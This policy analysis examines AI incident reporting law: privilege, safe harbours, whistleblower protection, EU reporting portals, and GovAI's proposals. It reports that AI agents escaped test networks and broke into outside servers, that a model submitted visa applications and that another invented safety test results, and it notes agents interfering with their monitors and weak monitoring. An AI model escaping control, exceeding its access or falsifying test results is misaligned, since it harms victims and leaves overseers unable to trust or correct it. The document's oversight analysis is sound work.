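The best evidence that legal risk makes reports less candid comes from ordinary cyberattacks. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with such attacks, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. They found that hacked companies often let a law firm hire and direct the technical investigators, because the findings are more likely to be privileged if they help lawyers prepare for litigation.

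The lawyers then try to protect the privilege in ways that make the findings less useful:

- They tell investigators not to recommend improvements to the company's defences.
- They limit direct contact between the investigators and the company's own staff.
- They prefer investigators who don't already work for the company, even though those investigators know its network less well.
- They restrict who inside the company may see the conclusions.
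- Where they can, they avoid having a written report at all.

These precautions respond to court decisions. In 2020 a federal court ordered the American bank Capital One to give a forensic report on its 2019 data breach to customers who were suing it. The bank's lawyers had directed the work, but the investigators already had a contract with the bank, and the court concluded that they would have written much the same report without a lawsuit. The bank had also given copies to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. A cautious lawyer would conclude that it is safer to write less down and share it with fewer people.

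*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) found that lawyers' contracts and communication rules also slowed incident response. The study combined 69 expert interviews with data on commercial relationships and used a workshop to check the findings.

Neither study measured how many reports left out important facts. The interviewees were not a random sample, and investigators may be inclined to blame lawyers for thin reports. But the account is credible because lawyers themselves described some of these practices, which make sense given how courts treat written findings.

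It is less clear how far this applies to frontier developers. They can face more legal risk than a hacked company, because their own agent may be the intruder. Seetharaman and Satter's sources said that OpenAI's legal advisers were among those who resisted a wider investigation, which OpenAI denies. But OpenAI and Anthropic both published long accounts in 2026 in which they admitted missed alerts and faulty test set-ups, and OpenAI did so while under legal scrutiny. Legal risk evidently doesn't make a candid account impossible, though OpenAI had less to gain from saying little because Hugging Face had already published its own account of the worst of these incidents.

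### How aviation protects people who report

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System keeps pilots' reports out of enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. It also limits penalties. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or licence suspension under four conditions:

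- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

If the payroll developer had the same protection, it would have to report by 3 April, ten days after its engineer found the login. If it should have noticed the unread alert on 10 March, the deadline would be 20 March. In the version where it ignored two warnings, it would probably not qualify, because the result of knowingly leaving a gateway open is hard to describe as inadvertent.

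Denmark offers clearer evidence than NASA's system that such protection increases reporting. In 2001 it introduced confidential reporting for air traffic controllers. They had to report but would not be punished for what they reported, except in cases such as accidents and sabotage. Nørbjerg (2003), of the Danish air traffic service, writes that the service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The duty to report was also new, so the protection may not explain the whole increase.

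The number of reports is weak evidence of how candid each one is. Pilots are also an imperfect comparison for companies, because a pilot mainly fears losing a licence, which the FAA can promise not to take away. A frontier developer also fears lawsuits from outsiders, and no regulator can waive those claims by itself.

### What protects a report now

No single protection covers all the recipients. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

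| Where the report goes | Can the public get it from the recipient? | Can officials use it against the developer? | Can a plaintiff use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Generally not | Yes, although filing is not an admission | Possibly, if a court orders disclosure |
| Cal OES or New York's AI office | Not under the state's public records law | Yes | Probably, through the developer's own copy |
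| CISA, under CIRCIA (duties not yet in force) | No | Generally not to regulate the reporter, if they learned the facts only from the report | No |
| Federal agencies, under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | No | Not to regulate the reporter's lawful activities | The reporter can't be sued for sharing the information, but can be sued over the incident |
| The SEC's public filing system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
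| The victim | The victim decides | Yes, if the victim passes it on | Yes |

The last row, which covers calls to the victim, matters most for the incidents of 2026. Such a call is often the most urgent and useful thing a developer can do, but it gets no special protection.

The 2015 act helps only with certain information. It protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators", such as a software flaw or a method of getting past a security control, if they follow the act's procedures. In the payroll case, this could cover a technical description of how the agent got through the gateway, but probably not an engineer's two ignored emails, because those describe the developer's management rather than a threat.

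The act is also about to expire, on 11 December according to 정 (2026), in the South Korean news report *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*. According to one account, its protections lapsed in January, but other reports from November and December describe the act as still in force. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill*.

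### The November advice and the December memorandum

At a White House meeting on 12 November, the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months or longer. An anonymous official said that the old standards for taking action over cyber incidents might be outdated and could discourage companies from sharing critical information, according to 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese account of the meeting. This was a change from October, when the task force threatened developers that reported late.

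Accounts differ on whom the advice would protect. 金融界 presents it as an incentive for AI companies. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a CSIS newsletter, describes relief for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) similarly describes a discussion about banks, energy firms and emergency services. In that account, standards for AI developers' own reports were a separate item, which Emil Michael presented.

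These groups have different interests. In the payroll case, relief for the victim would encourage the payroll company to report the break-in, but it would not make the developer more candid about the gateway.

A formal memorandum followed on 7 December. Geller (2026) reports in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* that agencies must review their policies on "cybersecurity vulnerabilities, incidents, and reporting" and take any lawful steps needed to encourage voluntary sharing. Agencies are to do this for 12 months. Stan (2026) reports in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* that the memorandum covers incidents companies have no legal duty to disclose, and that companies remain responsible for fixing the vulnerabilities they report.

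The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026) calls the memorandum a temporary fix in case Congress doesn't renew the 2015 act. The fix can only be partial, because the act bars certain lawsuits by statute, and a president cannot take away a private party's right to sue by writing to agencies.

The memorandum concerns cybersecurity and not model behaviour in general. Whether it helps a developer therefore depends on what the model did.

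| Event | Does the memorandum's subject cover it? |
|---|---|
| An agent logs in to the payroll company's server | Probably, as a cybersecurity incident and a fault in the test network |
| A model submits visa applications on a real government website | Doubtful, since the State Department said that its systems had not been compromised |
| A model invents the results of safety tests | Probably not, unless doing so broke a security policy |

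Even for the login, the protection would be limited. The memorandum is addressed to federal executive agencies, so it doesn't bind courts, European authorities or California's attorney general, who is already investigating the Hugging Face breach. Its effect on a developer will depend on what each agency promises. The Federal Trade Commission's decision would be important because the agency signalled possible legal action against AI companies shortly after the September accord. Its chairman sits on the task force and attended the November meeting.

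The 12-month limit creates another difficulty because federal agencies generally have five years to seek civil penalties. A developer that reports an incident in February 2027 could still face a case about it in 2029, under a different administration, unless the agency has made a commitment that still binds it then. A careful lawyer would want that commitment in writing before letting engineers speak freely.

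On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) also announced guidance for prosecutors on evaluating compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use advanced AI. One of the officials responsible encouraged companies to limit what AI agents may do, monitor them in real time and welcome independent testing. The announcement contains no promise about incident reports. The department's general policy already lets some companies avoid prosecution if they voluntarily report their own crimes, cooperate and fix the problem, but that is of little use to a developer that doesn't think it has committed a crime.

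### Do safe harbours protect negligence?

The main objection to a safe harbour is that a careless company could escape the consequences by reporting itself first. For example, alongside NASA's system for individuals, the FAA lets airlines disclose their own violations and usually avoid a fine if they correct them. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed through this programme that it had flown 46 aircraft without mandatory inspections for cracks. It kept flying them for about another week, and an FAA supervisor knew it was doing so. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

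Southwest had not met the programme's conditions because it hadn't stopped the violation. The case is therefore better evidence against failing to enforce a safe harbour's conditions than against safe harbours themselves. But the same failure could happen with an AI regulator if it were as close to the few companies it supervises as that supervisor was to Southwest.

Liability can also make companies more careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new AI rules, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. On this view, a developer that expects to pay for a break-in will check its gateways without a regulator telling it to. Kesari found that identity theft complaints fell when companies had to report breaches to state attorneys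 general, which is consistent with this view. A safe harbour that removed the expected cost of an incident would weaken the incentive to be careful.

How much it would weaken the incentive depends on how strong liability already is. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability law may be too weak to deal with harm from AI agents. Courts have few precedents for dividing responsibility between the company that built a model and the customer that gave it instructions. Liability also depends on reporting, because a developer can be held liable only for incidents that somebody discovers. If the payroll company never finds out whose agent logged in, it can't sue anyone.

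Supporters of safe harbours reply that the law can protect a report without protecting the conduct it describes. Once CIRCIA's reporting duties begin, for example, plaintiffs will not be able to use a company's report to CISA in court, or drafts written only to prepare it. They will still be able to obtain server logs and emails that existed anyway, and to question the engineers. American law on air accidents is similar. Plaintiffs seeking damages can't use the safety board's conclusions about the cause, but they can use its investigators' factual reports.

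In the payroll case, this would let the developer tell an authority about the two ignored warnings without giving the payroll company a written admission. The payroll company could still sue and ask for emails about the gateway, but it would have to find the evidence itself, just as if the developer had written no report.

This answers most of the objection, but a developer might stay cautious even if the report itself could never appear in court, because a plaintiff who knew what was in it would know which emails to ask for. If the law also barred evidence found by following up the report, a developer could protect damaging facts by reporting them, and courts would have to work out where each piece of evidence came from. CIRCIA's narrower protection is the better compromise, though reports will be somewhat less candid.

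A rule that keeps reports confidential must also not become an excuse for failing to tell the victim about the intrusion. The payroll company needs to know that somebody has been on its server so that it can change its password, but it doesn't need to see the engineer's emails.

### Who can notice what a report leaves out?

A regulator that reads "a configuration issue" can't tell from the report that anyone knew about it in January, but an employee might know. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee of a frontier developer in California can report a suspected violation of SB 53 to the authorities with legal protection against retaliation. Violations include failing to report a critical safety incident, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow the developer's own framework. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe a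 violation occurred, but doesn't have to be right.

Whether this helps in the payroll case depends on the developer's framework. The login is not a critical safety incident, so leaving the warnings out of a voluntary report doesn't break any reporting rule. But if the developer promised in its framework to fix known faults in test networks within a week, an employee could report that it hadn't.

The narrower group of staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents can also report catastrophic dangers that break no law. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not count as catastrophic, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to a single person. It is also unclear who belongs to the group. An employee on an information security team can't be sure they do, and people who are unsure whether the law protects them may well keep quiet.

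Large developers must give this group an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief the board every quarter. These briefings may encourage candour more than the threat of a penalty does, because directors who have been told about a danger can't easily claim later that they didn't know. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is negligible for a company with over $500 million in revenue. An employee can also sue for damages. Once the employee has shown that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove that it would have acted the same way without the report.

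The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer retaliation. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has run a confidential channel for such reports since November 2025. But the directive works through the laws of member states, so it would probably do little to protect an engineer fired in San Francisco.

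Outside reviewers are another check. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing goals nobody had given them. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. But examples that did not appear in the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

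Developers can have good reasons to withhold examples, such as not showing attackers where the monitoring fails, so the omission doesn't show that Anthropic's lawyers removed them. The document also wasn't an incident report. But a careful reader who saw only the public evidence would have overestimated the monitoring. An equivalent check for incident reports would be to let someone independent compare the report with the transcripts and emails behind it.

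METR could make that comparison because Anthropic gave it access, but no American law requires developers to give evaluators access. LawAI notes that SB 53 also doesn't protect evaluation companies from retaliation. An evaluator that told California about something alarming in a developer's private files could lose its access and have no claim under the act.

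## How could the duties be made to work together?

Technology companies mostly want existing reports to be easier to file, while many safety researchers want developers to report more incidents. These proposals solve different problems. Simpler filing would help a developer that must file five reports after its agent injures a patient, but it would not create a duty to report an agent that breaks into a server without hurting anyone, as several did in 2026.

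### One place to file in Europe

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point, an online portal where a company could send one notification to meet its duties under several EU laws. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run it. The proposal is part of the digital omnibus and is not yet law, although a separate part of the omnibus, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, is in force.

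According to *Digital omnibus* (2026), by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, the portal would take reports under the GDPR, NIS2, DORA, the EU's electronic identity rules and its directive on protecting critical entities such as power companies. The law firm Alston & Bird also lists the Cyber Resilience Act. The Commission left out AI Act reports, but DIGITALEUROPE wants to add them, arguing that AI incidents clearly bear on security or safety. Under the proposal, a developer could use the portal when hackers steal its chatbot users' data, but would still report to the AI Office separately when its model causes a serious incident.

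In the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden object to a single reporting portal. They argue that companies trust their national response teams, which both receive reports and help victims recover, and warn that one database of everyone's weaknesses would attract attackers. The European Central Bank supports the omnibus overall but thinks the portal would not reduce the burden on financial firms, according to MLex's *EU digital rulebook simplification wins ECB backing with caveats* (2026).

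CENTR (2026), which represents Europe's national domain name registries, objects that the portal would mainly help companies based outside the EU, since a European company usually answers to the authorities of one country. This objection is weaker for frontier AI, because most leading developers are American.

On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a different plan, with an entry point in each country and only an information point at EU level, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a working paper from June, explains how this could work. Each country would build its entry point around some core tasks and could add others, and ENISA would develop free software for countries that wanted it. The countries would try to make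 their systems work together, but a company with duties in three countries might still file in three places.

The Council's text is only a negotiating position. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) says the European Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027. CENTR thought in July that Parliament was inclined to keep the EU portal, so the final law could contain either version. The Commission's original timetable allows 18 months after the law enters into force to open the portal, plus up to six more if it doesn't work properly, according to a presentation circulated by the Council of the EU. If the law entered into force in September 2027, the portal would open between March and September 2029.

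Neither version would make reports much faster, because the deadlines in NIS2 and DORA would stay as they are. Under the June text, companies would have 96 hours instead of the GDPR's current 72 to notify the authority of a personal data breach, and would have to do so only if the breach was likely to put people at high risk.

DIGITALEUROPE wants to go further and replace the 24-hour early warnings with a common 72-hour deadline that starts only when a company confirms an incident. It argues that early deadlines take staff away from containing the incident and flood authorities with reports that are too incomplete to act on. That is a fair complaint about the early warnings, but starting the deadline at confirmation would reward companies for investigating slowly. In the payroll case, the developer would gain 16 days if the incident counted as confirmed when its lawyers reached their conclusion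 rather than when its engineer made the discovery. DIGITALEUROPE does not ask for the 72-hour rule to replace the AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems.

A portal could do more to make reports complete. Companies could add to their earlier reports, and an official could match a victim's report of an unknown intruder with a developer's report of an escaped agent. But this would work for AI incidents only if the portal accepted AI Act reports. The portal could also make reports less candid if every authority saw the same text, because the developer would write for the authority most likely to fine it. Restricting some fields to one authority would reduce that problem.

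### One form for AI incidents

A portal saves less work if each law keeps its own form. DIGITALEUROPE wants a single core template with a few extra fields for particular laws. The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, could serve as this template for AI. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The European Commission has said it wants its guidance on high-risk systems to align with the OECD's work.

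| Subject | OECD framework | Commission's form for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| The event | Description, first known date and country | Start and end dates, and the chain of events |
| The harm | Type, severity and people affected | The harm and who suffered it |
| The AI involved | The system, its developer and its deployer | The model and the evidence that it was involved |
| The context | Industry, business function and how widely the system is deployed | No matching item in the Code of Practice's list |

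The OECD's fields are better for comparing incidents across countries than for investigating a single incident, for which the Commission's are more useful. A developer that filled in only the OECD's mandatory fields could omit most of what another developer would need to prevent the same failure.

Both forms are better suited to a product in use than to an agent that has escaped from a test. An escaped agent has no industry or business function, and its developer is also its deployer. A form for control incidents would need to cover whether the agent still has access to anything, whether other copies of it are running, and whether the victim knows about the incident.

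It would also help if reports recorded both when the developer first had evidence of the incident and when someone there understood it. Regulators could then tell slow detection from slow reporting, which they can't do from California's four-item report. A "not yet checked" box would make it easier for companies to be candid. For example, a company that had read only four of eleven logs could say so without having to find careful wording.

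Even with a common form, each law would still have its own definition of a reportable event. DIGITALEUROPE therefore also wants a common threshold, based on NIS2's definition of a significant incident. That definition requires severe disruption or considerable damage, so it would suit outages and ordinary break-ins but exclude most AI control incidents.

### Reciprocity or federal pre-emption

Under reciprocity, a report made under one law satisfies another. California and New York have a form of this. Each lets developers follow a federal standard instead of its own if the state has found the federal one at least roughly as strict. In a small example from the EU omnibus, a company that reports an incident under the Cyber Resilience Act would not have to report the same information under NIS2. DIGITALEUROPE wants this to work in both directions.

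The Trump administration would prefer to block state AI laws. OpenAI made a similar proposal in March 2025, suggesting relief from state rules for developers that work voluntarily with the federal government. Pre-emption would give a developer one deadline and one recipient, and federal officials can compare an incident with classified intelligence that California doesn't have. Congress could also bar plaintiffs in every American court from using a report, which no state can do alone. That protection would probably do more to make developers candid than any change in the number of forms.

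However, reciprocity can provide the first two advantages without removing the state duty. If a later administration weakened the federal standard, California could stop accepting it, and developers would owe reports to the state again. After pre-emption, only Congress could restore the duty. Congress could also protect reports from use in court without pre-empting state law. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Singer and colleagues, argues that California's experiment can supply evidence for federal policy. That evidence would stop accumulating if Congress ended the experiment in its first or second year.

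The difference matters most if the federal standard is voluntary.

| The federal standard is voluntary, and the developer | Under reciprocity | Under pre-emption |
|---|---|---|
| Joins and reports | Meets both federal and state expectations | Reports to the federal government |
| Joins and doesn't report | Breaks state law | Breaks a promise |
| Doesn't join | Still owes the state a report | Owes no report under an AI law |

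A developer could also leave a voluntary scheme after its first embarrassing incident. Under pre-emption, the most careful companies would then supply most of the reports, and officials would struggle to tell whether a company that filed no reports was safe or had stopped taking part.

Reports can stay confidential without much loss, and confidentiality may make them more candid. But if the reporting standard itself is secret, a state can't show publicly that the standard is as strict as state law, an employee can't tell whether the company has broken it, and a victim doesn't know whether to expect a warning. CIRCIA is a better model because its rule will be public even though the reports won't be.

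Neither state's clause covers reports to European authorities. California's legislature could let developers that have signed the Code of Practice send Cal OES a copy of their report to the AI Office instead of a separate one. That report contains much more than California requires, and all the Code's deadlines would fit within California's 15 days if both periods started together. New York would have to keep its own 72-hour notice, since most of the Code's deadlines are longer.

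### Reporting more incidents

Zaheed Kara's September 2026 brief for GovAI focuses on gaps in the current rules. Kara argues that the rules don't reliably ensure that anyone reports an incident, investigates it independently or uses the findings to make other companies' systems safer. The brief makes seven recommendations, and the right-hand column gives, for each, a 2026 incident in which it might have made a difference.

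| GovAI's recommendation | Where it might have helped |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | On 27 June an alert showed agents probing OpenAI's research network, two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | EU law may not cover the Hugging Face breach, because the model chiefly responsible was unreleased |
| Investigate serious incidents and near misses independently | METR and Redwood agreed not to cover OpenAI's own investigation |
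| Make agents easier to trace | Hugging Face published its account on 16 July without knowing whose agents had broken in |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Anthropic found a January break-in in August by reading old transcripts |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI's legal advisers reportedly resisted a wider investigation, which OpenAI denies |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Claude filed one visa application in May and 19 more in August |

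A legislature that wanted developers to report near misses would first have to define them. "Anything that could have gone wrong" would cover much of ordinary testing. The federal agencies' definition of a control near miss is a better start, but it depends on whether the developer thinks a larger incident was foreseeable. A list of events would leave less room for argument. It could include an agent trying to leave its test network, using a password nobody gave it, or interfering with the tools that monitor it. In the payroll case, the developer would then have to report the attempt even if the gateway had blocked the agent.

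The recommendation to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use would have the most effect in the EU, since California and New York already cover unreleased models. But it wouldn't achieve much there unless the EU also broadened its definition of a reportable incident, because a model escape that caused none of the harms listed in the AI Act would probably still not be reportable.

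To reconstruct an escape, an investigator would need the agent's transcript, the exact version of the model, its instructions, the network records and the monitoring alerts, including when someone opened each alert. The alerts would also let an outsider check a developer's claim about when it discovered an incident. How long developers keep these records matters as much as which ones they keep. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, it could not have searched January's transcripts in August.

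Storing everything would mean keeping private information from customers' transcripts, and some customers choose a service because it keeps no records. A preservation rule could begin with tests and internal use, where the developer's own staff gave the instructions and most of the 2026 incidents happened.

**Independent investigation.** Voluntary investigations have been useful but limited in scope, and GovAI points out that they left important questions unanswered. A public investigator with a right to see transcripts and interview staff could ask those questions without the developer's permission and notice what a report left out. The US National Transportation Safety Board is a good model because it finds causes but does not fine anyone, so engineers can talk to it more easily.

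Such a body would need a rule for choosing cases. Damage alone is a poor guide, because whether an escaped agent does damage can depend on luck. The body might do better to consider what the agent was able to do and whether the same fault exists elsewhere. Finding investigators would also be hard, since many of the people with the right skills work for the developers. And if the EU, California and New York each investigated the same escape, the developer would face duplicate investigations, which would be much more expensive than duplicate reports. The authorities would need to agree in advance on which of them leads.

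### Would small agencies drown in reports?

The most serious objection to wider triggers is that the reports would go unread. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, The Future Society's summary of a discussion among 36 experts in London in December 2025, says that narrow definitions leave out near misses and early warning signs, while broad ones create too much noise. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, recommends mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses. The Frontier Model Forum largely agrees.

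A rough calculation shows why the objection is reasonable. At the highest ratio that Wei and Heim cite, 300 to one, the four break-ins that Anthropic found would have come with 1,200 near misses. Spread over a year, that is about 23 a week from one developer. Five such developers would produce over 100 a week, or about three for each member of the AI Office's evaluation unit. The true ratio for AI agents could be far higher or lower.

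A voluntary channel would solve the volume problem, but it relies on companies choosing to use it, which few American railways did. There are so few frontier developers that if even one or two did not take part, the channel could miss a large share of the incidents.

Graded deadlines would be a sensible compromise. The schedule below is one way to build them, using periods that already exist in some law.

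| Event | First notice | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| An agent has injured someone, or the danger continues | 24 hours | Full report and independent investigation |
| An agent enters an outsider's system without measurable harm | 72 hours | Root cause within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| A safeguard stops an agent from leaving its test network | Summary every three months, grouped by cause | Details if the authority asks |

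Grouping events by cause matters more than the length of the deadline. If one faulty gateway leads to 300 blocked attempts, an official needs to read about the gateway only once. California could add near misses to the regular summaries that large developers already send it. A developer might put a serious event in the category with the longest deadline, but an auditor could discourage this by checking a sample of the underlying records.

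More reports would not by themselves prevent incidents. The Future Society warns that a reporting duty without enforcement only documents incidents faster. It also doubts that regulators usually have the expertise to interpret what developers tell them. A government that adopted GovAI's wider triggers without hiring more staff would probably receive many more reports and learn little from them.

### Agreements between countries

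Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want a report when a model causes serious harm within their borders. If each government wrote its own rule, developers would face far more duplication than they do now. The Future Society recommends shared collections of incident reports, so that one country could see a pattern that began in another. It also notes that India has announced a national AI incident database.

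The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering the disclosure of risks and incidents. The compact would commit governments, and each would still have to write a duty that binds developers. But it could help by setting a shared definition of an incident and a minimum list of fields for reports before more countries legislate. A vague promise of "appropriate disclosure" would add little to what companies already promised in Seoul in 2024.

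### The Hamburg server again

In the earlier Hamburg example, an unreleased model escapes from a test on 1 March 2027, enters a German company's server and copies the bank details of 2,000 people. The developer's staff find the records on 20 March, trace them to the company on 22 March and call it that day.

The table shows how the reports would change if each of the two most developed proposals were already in force. The middle column combines the Council's national entry points with the longer GDPR deadline in the June text. The right-hand column assumes lawmakers adopt GovAI's wider triggers but keep today's deadlines, and that the periods start on 20 March.

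| Report | Today | Council's plan | GovAI's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg company's GDPR notice | Due 25 March | Due 26 March, and only if the risk to people is high | Due 25 March |
| Hamburg company's NIS2 reports, if it is covered | Due 23 March, 25 March and 25 April | Same dates, through Germany's entry point | Same dates |
| Developer's report to the AI Office | Doubtful | Still doubtful, and separate | Required by 25 March |
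| Developer's report to California | None | None | Required by 4 April |
| Independent investigation | None required | None required | Required if the incident is serious enough |

The Council's plan would save the Hamburg company some work by letting it send its reports through one German website. It would change nothing for the developer, whose report to the AI Office doesn't go through the entry point. Authorities could still fail to connect the two companies' reports.

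Under GovAI's recommendations, the AI Office and California would certainly both learn of the incident and receive much the same facts. The developer would also have to report to New York by 23 March if the model had enough of a link to the state. Closing the gaps would therefore create some of the duplication that companies complain about, which makes reciprocity more valuable. Sending one full report to the AI Office, with a copy to California, would avoid most of this duplication.

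Neither plan shortens the 19 days the developer took to find the records. Better tracing could, but only if somebody else noticed the copying first. Suppose the Hamburg company had seen it on 5 March. If developers had to publish the network addresses their test agents use, along with a telephone number, the company could call that afternoon. The developer would know about the escape 15 days sooner, and its report to the AI Office would be due on 10 March. This wouldn't work if the agent had gone through somebody else's computer, because the company would then see that computer's address.
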